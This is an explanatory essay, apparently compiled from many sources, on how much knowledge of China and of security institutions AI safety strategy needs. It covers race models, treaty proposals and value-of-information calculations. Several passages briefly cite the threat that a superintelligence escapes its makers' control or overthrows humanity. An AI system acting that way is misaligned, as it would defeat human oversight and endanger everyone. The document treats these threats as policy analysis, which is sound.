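# How Much China and National-Security Expertise AI Safety Strategy Requires

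## The disagreement over what AI safety strategists need to know

AI safety strategy is the choice of policies and plans meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence. Technical safety researchers, by contrast, try to make AI models themselves reliable and controllable. Strategists ask whether the United States should restrict sales of AI chips to China, whether a treaty could limit the most dangerous projects, and how heavily a company should guard its models against theft. They disagree about whether they most need to understand governments or the technology. Some hold that good strategy depends on knowing how Chinese leaders decide and how security institutions work. Others hold that the course of the technology settles most questions, whoever is in charge. This includes how fast AI improves, how much computing power it takes, how hard it is to control and whether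 it favours attackers or defenders.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work at human level. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, expects little time to pass between the two. MIRI's *The Problem* bases this expectation on history. Once people have found a way to automate a computational task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better and faster than any human.

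AI progress depends heavily on compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. With more compute, a developer can train larger models on more data and try out more ideas. Chips are also physical objects that a government can count. These facts explain the interest in compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling, tracking or limiting compute. One tool for this is export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad, in this case advanced chips and the machines that make them. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are much harder to contain, because a thief can copy them like any other file and whoever has them can run the model. Any agreement between rivals also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping it.

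The rivals in nearly all of this writing are the United States and China, which together produce over 40% of the world's output, according to *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Beijing published a national AI plan in 2017, and American technology companies have since promoted the idea of an AI race to Washington. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Officials of the two governments also sometimes discuss AI directly (track 1 dialogue), unofficial experts meet without them (track 2), and some meetings include both (track 1.5).

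### Four kinds of expertise

China expertise means knowing Chinese politics, institutions, industry and language well enough to interpret Chinese sources and predict Chinese behaviour. National-security expertise means working knowledge of deterrence (discouraging an attack by threatening a costly response), intelligence, arms control and the government bodies that handle them. Each covers several skills, so a strategist who says "we need someone who understands China" could mean any of several specialists, most of whom could not do each other's jobs.

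Someone who studies Chinese elite politics and policy-making would try to answer questions such as who could order a company to stop if Communist Party leaders came to fear that an AI might escape control, and who would have passed the warning to those leaders. Few people outside China work on these questions. In 2022, Pradyumna Prasad and Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, made a rough count and found perhaps a dozen American researchers outside government who focused on how the Party's top leadership makes decisions. They warned that some of their numbers could be wrong by a factor of two.

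Other questions require knowledge of the Chinese AI industry, such as how much DeepSeek or Alibaba would slow down without foreign chips and what they would do instead. Answering them takes familiarity with Chinese companies and chip factories, and enough machine learning knowledge to judge a technical paper. Someone could spend a lifetime reading Party documents without learning these things. Schneider and Prasad counted about five specialists in Chinese semiconductor policy.

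A third field is Chinese military and diplomatic doctrine, which is relevant to questions such as whether Beijing would treat sabotage of a Chinese data centre as an act of war. China has a declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and writers on AI sometimes cite it as a sign of peaceful intent. A specialist can help judge how far the armed forces' planning follows that declaration. By the same 2022 count, about 20 Americans outside government studied the Chinese military, and perhaps five of them studied its nuclear policy.

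Understanding how security institutions work, finally, does not require Mandarin. It involves knowing which agency would check that a rival's data centres stay within an agreed limit, what it could tell allies without exposing its sources, and how quickly a government could act on the result. AI safety writers often lack this background, and some admit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI called for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They introduce *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* by saying they are "not policymakers" and "not well-versed in international law".

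### The case that strategy needs it

People in the field noticed the shortage early. Carrick Flynn's 2017 *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* listed the knowledge that would most help the study of AI strategy. Flynn recruited staff for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme. The list began with "Mandarin and/or Chinese politics and/or the Chinese ML community" (machine learning), followed by international relations, high-level experience in policy, diplomacy and defence circles, and then forecasting, quantitative social science and law. Flynn expected people with this knowledge to help with the design of institutions, cooperation between governments and the dynamics of arms races.

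Yet Flynn thought "disentanglement research" was scarcer. This was Flynn's term for turning vague, complicated problems into questions that other people could answer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was its model practitioner. Flynn held that most concrete policy work had to wait until somebody had clarified questions such as whether advanced AI would leave the world with one dominant power or several, and whether governments should want tighter or looser intellectual-property law for machine learning. Flynn also thought that pushing policies too early was dangerous, since it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. On this view, China specialists are useful but have few well-posed questions to work on until the conceptual researchers have done their part.

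Some colleagues who reviewed the draft doubted that conceptual work was so central. They disagreed with Flynn mainly about how many well-defined questions were already available and how much answering them would help. A reader with experience of the medical establishment objected more sharply that ten clever outsiders generating hypotheses about how medicine works as an institution would mostly "hallucinate some nonsense", which someone with years inside it could refute in minutes. If AI strategy depends on equally complicated governments and companies, it needs people who have worked in them. The objection is strong when a plan depends on a particular organisation, such as a Chinese ministry or the US Commerce Department, but much weaker on a question like whether anyone could control a superintelligence, because no institution has the answer. Flynn has since marked the post "No longer endorsed"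 without giving a reason, so it is best read as a record of what a well-placed recruiter believed in 2017, when there were few concrete proposals for specialists to examine.

80,000 Hours makes a fuller argument for China expertise. Reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe benefits every country, but a country that slows down for safety bears the full burden and gets only part of the benefit. Economists call this a public goods problem, and governments tend to underprovide such goods unless they coordinate, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Coordination over AI looks harder because being first may bring large rewards. It also won't happen on its own between the United States and China, which are close to parity and differ on what makes a government legitimate. China has taken some steps that coordination could build on. Its rules have required security assessments of generative AI since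 2023, and its government acknowledged the danger of losing human control in a 2025 framework. 80,000 Hours roughly guesses that fewer than a hundred people work full-time on bringing the two sides together, so each newcomer should make more of a difference. Knowledge of China also stays useful if a person's plans to work on AI fall through.

The last two of these points are reasons to choose this career, since an additional specialist may be a good bet, but they leave open whether the specialist's knowledge would change anyone's strategy. The earlier points matter directly for strategy, but only if coordination is possible and misunderstanding is part of what prevents it. 80,000 Hours expects the typical person on this path to have little impact, because having an impact requires being in the right place when the decisions come, judging them well, and facing a coordination problem that is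 solvable but would not have solved itself. It also says that it is hard to predict which expertise will be needed, and it calls its own review a shallow investigation.

80,000 Hours' companion guide, *Experience with an emerging power (especially China)*, explains more clearly how this knowledge would be used in practice. Working with foreign organisations takes good intuitions about how each side will react to different messages and proposals. Anyone who drafts a treaty or designs a sanction already relies on such intuitions, trained or not. Three times as many American students learn French as Chinese, which gives some idea of how many people lack training.

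Schneider doubts that governments have the matter covered. Former American intelligence officials told him that secret information improves analysis of China over the next one to three months, and that the advantage starts to fade quickly beyond three to six months. Their accounts are anecdotal, but the pattern is plausible, and AI strategy mostly concerns years.

The complaint became more pointed in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had warned that authoritarian states could use superintelligence for world conquest. *AI Safety Needs To Get Serious About Chinese Political Culture*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that his picture might rest on a crude analogy between the Chinese Communist Party and the Soviet Union. It tentatively described Beijing as caring about its security, Taiwan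 and the ethnic Chinese people, and as wanting to dominate other countries only as far as needed to keep expansionist powers from threatening it. If so, China might be less inclined to race for AGI and more open to the argument that AGI is dangerous. The post also raised the concern that invoking China to win support in Washington for better cybersecurity or export controls could do more harm than good if the threat was exaggerated.

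The post is weak evidence about China, as its author acknowledged, having no expertise and not yet having read Aschenbrenner's text. It is better evidence about the AI safety community, where people were forming strong views on Chinese intentions from summaries of other people's summaries. A reader who had spent a decade in China replied that even bestselling books on the country mislead, and that spotting the errors takes something like a degree in Chinese studies. The author had asked for basic summaries of China's political beliefs. Reading lists existed, including the *China x AI Reference List* (2025), first published in February 2024, but a reader who recommended one such list cautioned that it had little on China's general political aims.

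Another reply pointed to a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its researchers had also looked at China's institutions and concluded that AI catastrophes were especially likely to originate in China, because of the Party's record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of news about accidents. Attention to Chinese politics can therefore push strategy in different directions, since it might make a treaty look more attainable and a Chinese accident look more likely.

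Confident guesses in the opposite direction have also been wrong. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, collects old statements from the community that its author considers refuted. One person had written that China had neither the resources to compete with the United States on AGI nor any interest in doing so. Chinese laboratories now have models that compete near the frontier, so the claim about resources looks wrong, but the claim about interest is harder to judge. At least one of the people quoted rejected the criticism, and a list compiled in hindsight will naturally favour failed predictions.

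### The case that the technology settles it

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the opposite conclusion from one technical premise. They argue that nobody knows, or is close to knowing, how to make a superintelligence follow its makers' intentions, so whoever builds one will lose control of it and everyone will die, including the builder. If they are right, it does not matter who builds it. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's companion website, they call AI development "a race to suicide" and reason that any government that understood this would want a treaty and help enforce it. They argue that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not fired them at its enemies, because its leaders do not want to die.

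People who expect some country to cheat, they say, are picturing different odds, perhaps a 95% chance of great wealth and power for the builder and a 5% chance that everyone dies. The technical estimate of the risk determines how much differences between leaders matter. At a 5% risk, building is worthwhile for any leader who values victory at more than one-nineteenth of the value of survival. Leaders could easily differ on that because of ambition, ideology and fear of the rival, so it would help to understand Xi Jinping well. If the odds were reversed, victory would have to be worth more than nineteen times as much as survival, and no plausible difference between Chinese and American leaders is nearly that large.

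That is the argument's strength, but also where it can fail. A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, found that Yudkowsky and Soares had left three things unsettled: how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. If the risk is somewhere in the middle, the differences between leaders matter again. Leaders also act on the danger they perceive, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that whether leaders will come to believe in it is an open question. Persuading the Party's top leadership is a problem in Chinese elite politics. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that signatories may have to use military force against a state that presses ahead, which is a problem in deterrence.

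MIRI's draft treaty also takes engineering knowledge to write and a different skill to get signed. It would cap the scale of AI training, measured in FLOP (the individual arithmetic operations that a training run uses), and verify the caps by tracking chips and checking what they are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) judges the scheme "technically sufficient" if governments adopted it immediately, but adds that the political will for it does not yet exist.

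A second argument is that even if somebody could control a superintelligence, a country's past behaviour would predict little about how it would use one. Readers raised it in response to Arjun Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome*, which tried to calm fears of a Chinese takeover by citing China's record. China has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. China spends 1.7% of its output on defence, compared with 3.4% for the United States. One reader answered that if China had a monopoly on superintelligence and could take over the world easily and at almost no cost, "obviously they would do so". Another argued that AGI would probably either escape control or radically change the power structure and values of the country that won the race, so past evidence could not support strong judgements. A country may also have shown restraint only because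 it was weak. Panickssery conceded part of this, noting that a European who dismissed American industrialisation in 1895 because the United States had almost no army would soon have had reason to regret it.

This argument weakens the hawks' case as much as Panickssery's. If history is a poor guide to what China would do with superintelligence, it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's forecast of conquest either. The argument also applies only after AI has transformed states, which it may do. Until then, existing governments, with their present leaders and habits, will decide whether to restrict chips, sign treaties or answer a threat. How much the expertise matters therefore depends on how many of the important decisions come before the transformation, which depends largely on how fast the technology develops.

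A more modest version of the argument makes no claim about extinction. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, starts from an estimate that the United States has about ten times China's compute, which is worth a lead of one to two years. It argues that safety rules would cause too little delay to matter against that lead, a conclusion that doesn't depend on any theory of what Beijing wants. The inputs could change, however, and estimating China's compute requires some knowledge of Chinese industry, so both camps need to know how many chips Chinese factories can make and how many foreign chips get through export controls.

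### Three questions for any proposal

The dispute is hard to settle in general terms because each side can choose examples that suit it. It becomes more tractable when a planner takes one proposal at a time and asks what the technical facts alone would suggest, what knowledge of China or of security institutions adds, and whether that knowledge changes the recommended action.

The last of these matters most, because knowledge can be accurate and relevant to the topic without changing the decision. For example, Panickssery's essay included the claim that China had never attacked a country it did not border. Readers who knew more history pointed out that a Chinese fleet had invaded a kingdom in Sri Lanka in the fifteenth century, and that Chinese forces later crossed the sea to take Taiwan from the Dutch. They were right, but the correction should not change anyone's view of chip policy. By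 contrast, showing that the officials who now supervise Chinese AI companies take the loss of control seriously would change the case for seeking an agreement.

A specialist's advice can change a planner's actions without reversing them. The planner might keep the same policy but change its timing, its wording or the channel through which one government tells the other about it. Consulting a specialist can also be worthwhile even if the plan stays the same. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out on average if the planner learns a fact before deciding, and that average includes cases in which the answer would have been different.

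## When knowing the other government's intentions changes a decision

A planner can calculate the value of learning a rival's intentions by comparing the average payoff of the best choice on present knowledge with the average payoff of choosing after learning them. The difference is the most the planner should spend to find out.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose Washington is choosing between racing China to develop AI and agreeing with China on a mutual limit. Using illustrative numbers on an arbitrary scale, the limit is worth 90 if China keeps it and 50 if China cheats, while racing is worth 70 either way. American officials put the chance that China would comply at 0.4. The limit is then worth 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50 = 66 on average, which is less than 70, so they race.

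With a perfect forecast of China's behaviour, they would choose the limit in the four cases out of ten where China complies, scoring 90, and race in the other six, scoring 70. The average is 78, which is 8 more than their best choice would average without the forecast.

Real forecasters make mistakes. Suppose one is right 70% of the time, both when China would comply and when it would cheat. A forecast of compliance then raises the chance of compliance from 40% to about 61%. The limit is now worth about 74, so officials should choose it. Averaged over both possible forecasts, the value of the decision rises from 70 to 72. If the forecaster is right only 60% of the time, a forecast of compliance raises the chance to just 50%. The limit is then worth 70, the same as racing, so the advice adds nothing. If the forecaster is right half the time and officials follow the advice anyway, the average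 falls to 68. Whether specialists on China are right more than 60% of the time on forecasts like this is an empirical question.

Technical facts, such as how likely a hurried project is to lose control of its AI, largely determine the value of racing, and so whether knowing China's intentions can change the decision. If technical evidence pushed that value below 50, the limit would be better even with a cheating partner. Above 90, racing would be better even with an honest one. In both cases, a perfect forecast of China's behaviour is worth nothing. Between 50 and 90, the forecast can change the decision. It is worth the most, 9.6, when racing is worth 66 and the officials are evenly torn between racing and the limit. When racing is worth 85, the forecast is worth only 2.

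We can use the same method to decide which question to study first. Suppose 70 is only an average, and racing is equally likely to be worth 40 or 100. Learning which value is correct would add 13, more than the perfect forecast of China, and the forecast would then add nothing further. If the two possible values were 60 and 80, learning which is correct would add only 3, and a forecast of China would still be useful afterwards. The more widely technical experts disagree, the stronger the case for settling their disagreement first.

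Officials can also try to raise the 0.4 chance of compliance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but that no such certainty exists and one side's conduct influences the other's. A diplomat who raised the chance of compliance to 0.6 would make the limit worth 74, a gain of 4, which is twice what the forecaster who is right 70% of the time provides. Verification could also help. If inspectors caught cheating early enough to raise the value of a broken limit from 50 to 60, the limit would be worth 72, and officials should choose it without learning anything more about China's intentions. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that because an uncontrolled race would be so much worse than mutual restraint, even verification that is far from perfect could make cooperation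 possible.

### Information that both sides have

In the example, a forecast cannot hurt officials who know how reliable it is, because they can ignore it. But learning about each other can hurt rivals, because each reacts to what the other now knows. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models of technology races, mostly by varying what each side knows about the other's capabilities.

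*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to a rival, where e measures enmity, while a disaster is worth 0. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

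They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public.

When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, so at full enmity a team ahead by 0.3 takes only 30% of full precautions and runs a 70% risk of disaster. When capabilities are private, a team takes large risks only if it knows it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which happens less often.

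The result can reverse when the rivals are less hostile. With enmity at 0.5 and μ = 1, which makes cutting corners count for more relative to skill, the risk is 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. Whether two governments should reveal their progress therefore depends partly on how much each would mind the other winning, which country specialists study. Total ignorance is still the safest condition, but it is hardly available now. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams came close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build or which route would lead there. Developers today know far more about both.

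Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. Their model has two states and a decisiveness parameter, m, which sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. If one of two evenly matched states cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when m is 1, to 65% when m is 6 and to 88% when m is 20.

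In the model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and the risk is never higher when states know no one's capabilities than when each knows only its own. When all capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically. Where luck matters a great deal, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so the first effect is stronger and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In the main simulation (enmity 0.9, μ = 1.44), private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness (m) passes about 6.

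Decisiveness depends largely on the technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low while nobody knows what will work and high once the route is clear. In their example, the atomic bomb, estimates from 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it greatly increased its funding. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states should be open about their capabilities early in a race and that secrecy is safer near the end.

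They also warned against hype about language models, partly because experts then thought that human-level AI was decades away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many people now expect AGI within a decade. If progress has also become more predictable, the case for openness in this model is weaker than it was in 2023.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up, but offered no proof. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the US government learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode shows that a government can misjudge a rival badly, but it is weaker evidence that better information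 would have prevented the build-up, because the United States kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

The atomic bomb is a better example of a misjudgement that mattered, because a mistaken view of Germany's progress affected what at least one influential person did. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, "I would have done nothing for the bomb".

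In both models, each side chooses its safety level once, but in practice governments and companies can watch one another and adjust, which gives openness another advantage. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If each firm can hide its newest capabilities until it releases them, mutual restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks it can build a larger lead before the other responds.

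An earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models trust directly. Each firm suspects that its rival may never stop, whatever the danger. In one numerical example, a race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster, and a firm takes two units on average to notice that its rival has stopped. If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is below about 9%, both firms race until disaster. Between 9% and 17%, they may or may not. Above 17%, the chance that two firms willing to stop will race forever shrinks quickly as trust grows. A little trust can change the outcome in this example because the danger is so extreme.

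Faster monitoring can also do harm. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of competing firms, if the chance that the rival is willing to stop is about 8%, both firms may stop together as long as detection takes more than 2.3 units of time on average. With a shorter delay, each firm prefers to wait until it sees the other stop, so both keep racing. Stopping becomes worthwhile again only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 units. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only that the model may apply to the United States and China.

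### Four strategic situations

People who think a race is inevitable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this description is right only when the risk of disaster is low. If the rival pauses, a government that builds alone will either win or destroy everyone, which is the gamble Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Pausing is better than taking that gamble once the chance of disaster exceeds W / (W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad disaster is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will.

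The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, because a government can't lose to a rival that is pausing. But the worse losing would be, the more confident each government needs to be that the other will pause. Suppose there is a 20% risk of a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. In the post's model, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a government should pause when it thinks the rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad, it should pause when it thinks the rival is at least 62% likely to. A hawk and a dove who agree on every technical estimate could therefore need different levels of confidence that China will pause, because they disagree about how bad losing would be.

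Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interests. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. In the model a front-runner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. Four quantities determine what they do:

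- the capability gap, Δ, which is the size of the front-runner's lead;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (the winner takes all);
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the outcome depend less on the lead.

A country that pauses has a safety level of 1. A country that races has a safety level, s, of 0.85, meaning a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. It also moves faster than a rival that pauses, and B = (1 − s) / σ measures how much the extra speed helps.

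Each country has two thresholds. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. A country will pause if its rival pauses when

C ≥ W × q × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

and will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ s × W × q × (e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1.

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. The table gives the thresholds for a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1). The lead in the last two columns is 0.2, enough for the front-runner to win 88% of the time if both countries make the same choice.

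| Minimum cost of disaster (C) at which a country pauses | Either country, level race | Front-runner, lead of 0.2 | Laggard, 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival pauses | 1.6 | Any cost | 3.6 |
| Even if the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

In a level race, both countries race if a disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. Above a ratio of 8.9, both pause whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony. Between those ratios is Trust, where each country pauses if it expects the other to and races otherwise. The lead of 0.2 produces a fourth situation, Subversion, when the ratio is between 1.4 and 3.6. The front-runner then pauses whatever the laggard does, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake a careful leader.

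Knowing the rival's intentions is most useful in Trust, which corresponds to the band between 50 and 90 in the earlier example. With these settings, Trust disappears once the front-runner's chance of winning passes about 79%. Beyond that, a front-runner that fears disaster enough to pause at all would pause even if its rival raced, so it doesn't need to know what the rival will do. Scott Alexander estimated an American lead of one to two years, but nobody has a reliable way to convert that into a value of Δ. If the lead is large in the model's terms, Washington has less need to predict Beijing's choice, and it is more useful to know the size of the lead and the danger of the technology.

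Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk by judgement, rather than taking it from a survey. They cite researchers' median estimates of human extinction from AI, which are around 5%, and note that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. They also cite an earlier survey in which the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Their figure falls within that range, and they warn that such surveys are very uncertain. The respondents were also estimating the overall danger from AI, not the extra danger that racing adds. Lowering the risk in the model to 5% moves the two thresholds for a level race from 1.6 and 8.9 to 2.9 and 5.2, so Trust covers a much narrower range of costs.

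The model's version of a pause is also optimistic. If both countries pause, one of them still wins, with the same odds as if both had raced but no risk of disaster. This assumes that the delay completely solves the safety problem. The thresholds would change if some risk remained after the delay, or if pausing meant giving up the benefits of superintelligence.

Fudenberg and Koh found a similar pattern by a different route in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Of their two basic patterns, only constant racing can last when the risk is low, both racing and restraint can last at intermediate risk, and only restraint can last when the risk is high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and disaster strikes everyone. The prospect of a worse disaster does not deter racing, and it widens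 the range of conditions in which players deploy AI even though they expect to end up worse off. This is probably because waiting does not protect a player from a disaster the rival causes. If Beijing would deploy a dangerous system whatever Washington did, restraint would give up the prize and leave much of the danger in place. Which model fits depends partly on how the rival would respond to restraint, which cannot be learned from technical measurements.

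### What the models leave out

The models treat each country or firm as a single decision-maker, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real policy comes out of "nested games" among people inside each country, and that the American election cycle rewards short-term choices. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety as a sign that governments had begun to take the risk seriously, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A Chinese analyst who had used the order to forecast American policy would have been wrong, even though American politics are unusually open to study.

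Domestic politics also changes which knowledge is worth having. Suppose the 0.4 chance of Chinese compliance in the first example combines an 80% chance that the leaders intend to comply with a separate 50% chance that they can make companies and ministries obey. Knowing the leaders' intentions perfectly would then be worth nothing, because even if they were sincere, the chance of compliance would be only 50%, and the limit would be worth no more than racing. Learning whether the state could enforce the limit would be worth 6, since a capable state would comply 80% of the time. If the two percentages were swapped, the two values would be too. A planner would therefore need to know whether the leaders' intentions or their ability to enforce the limit was more doubtful before deciding whether to consult a specialist in elite politics or someone who knows Chinese companies and regulators.

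Misperception is harder to fit into these models because most of them give both sides the same beliefs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, assume that both countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. Roussel and colleagues use one value of C for both countries. Suppose instead that the United States rates the harm from a disaster at 3 and China rates it at 1. In a level race with the settings in the table, the United States would pause if China did, but China would race regardless. If Washington wrongly assumed that Beijing shared its fear and paused alone, its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 18%, while the risk of disaster would fall only from 15% to 12%. Underestimating the other side's fear is also harmful. If both countries rated the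 harm at 3 but each thought the other rated it at 1, both would race and run a 15% risk that a mutual pause would have avoided.

Roussel and colleagues accept that governments act on the cost they perceive, and argue that the perceived cost is rising. But most of their evidence comes from the West, including American opinion polls, open letters signed by Western researchers and executives, and new government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. They offer little evidence of how Chinese leaders see the risk, which is half of the information the model requires.

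Capabilities may be nearly as hard to judge as beliefs. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments can look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that even within one government, military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders each have their own view of what is uncertain. A track 2 meeting might correct the scientists' view without reaching the people who decide.

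Finally, leaders may not have the preferences that the models assume. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team prefers a disaster to a rival's triumph. They said that stronger hatred was possible but outside the paper's scope. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the harm from a disaster vary between states and suggested that autocracies might mind it less, because research on war has found democracies more careful about casualties. In their model, a race against such a state is more dangerous, partly because the democracy cuts its own safety level in response. Their suggestion assumes that attitudes toward war casualties carry over to laboratory accidents, though, and a ruling party that stakes its legitimacy on stability might fear a disaster more than an elected government would.

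Leaders also have personal reasons that are not counted in a national payoff. A reader of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observed that getting superintelligence quickly could let an ageing decision-maker live almost indefinitely, so a gamble that is bad for the country might look attractive to the person taking it. The post's author doubted that heads of government think this way, but thought AI company chief executives very well might.

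## The claim that China is racing to build AGI

In the earlier example, the chance that China would keep to a mutual limit was 0.4. Anyone who believes that Beijing is already racing to build AGI will put it much lower. Americans have made that claim since at least 2017. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI, in meetings with American intelligence officials, asked for billions of dollars of public money on the grounds that China had already begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". According to Transformer, one official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024, two documents turned the idea into proposals for national policy.

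### Two documents from 2024

When Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness in June 2024, he did not think China was racing to build AGI yet, though the essay's reputation suggests otherwise. He rated Chinese models as at best equal to those of America's second-tier labs, and he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. His evidence was about what China would be able to do by then.

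Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, though he estimated that Huawei's version cost two to three times as much for the same performance. He thought China could afford that because manufacturing the processor accounts for less than 5% of what Nvidia charges for a chip. Electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. America's main advantage was in algorithms. He thought this advantage might soon be equivalent to a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power, but security at American laboratories was so weak that China could steal the algorithms. He rejected the objection that stolen methods are useless without practical experience, because Chinese teams already knew how to train large models and someone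 could explain the key ideas in a one-hour call.

Aschenbrenner admitted that he did not know the Party's intentions, but he inferred them from the stakes. He expected that as AI revenues grew and AI began to automate software engineering, Chinese leaders would see how falling behind would damage their national power. He therefore argued that Americans should plan for a "full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He wanted the United States to secure its laboratories, build the largest data centres at home and use AI for its own defence. The goal was a lead of about two years, part of which could be used to make superintelligence safe. The United States would offer China a deal only once an American win was clear. He considered an earlier treaty fanciful, because a country that cheated could gain a permanent advantage from a few months of secret work. Shortly after publishing, he launched a hedge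 fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he now has a financial stake in the forecast.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, went further in November 2024. Its *2024 Report to Congress* listed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI first among its ten key recommendations. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a priority rating. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly to use some of it for safety, but the commission's recommendation has no provision for controlling an AGI.

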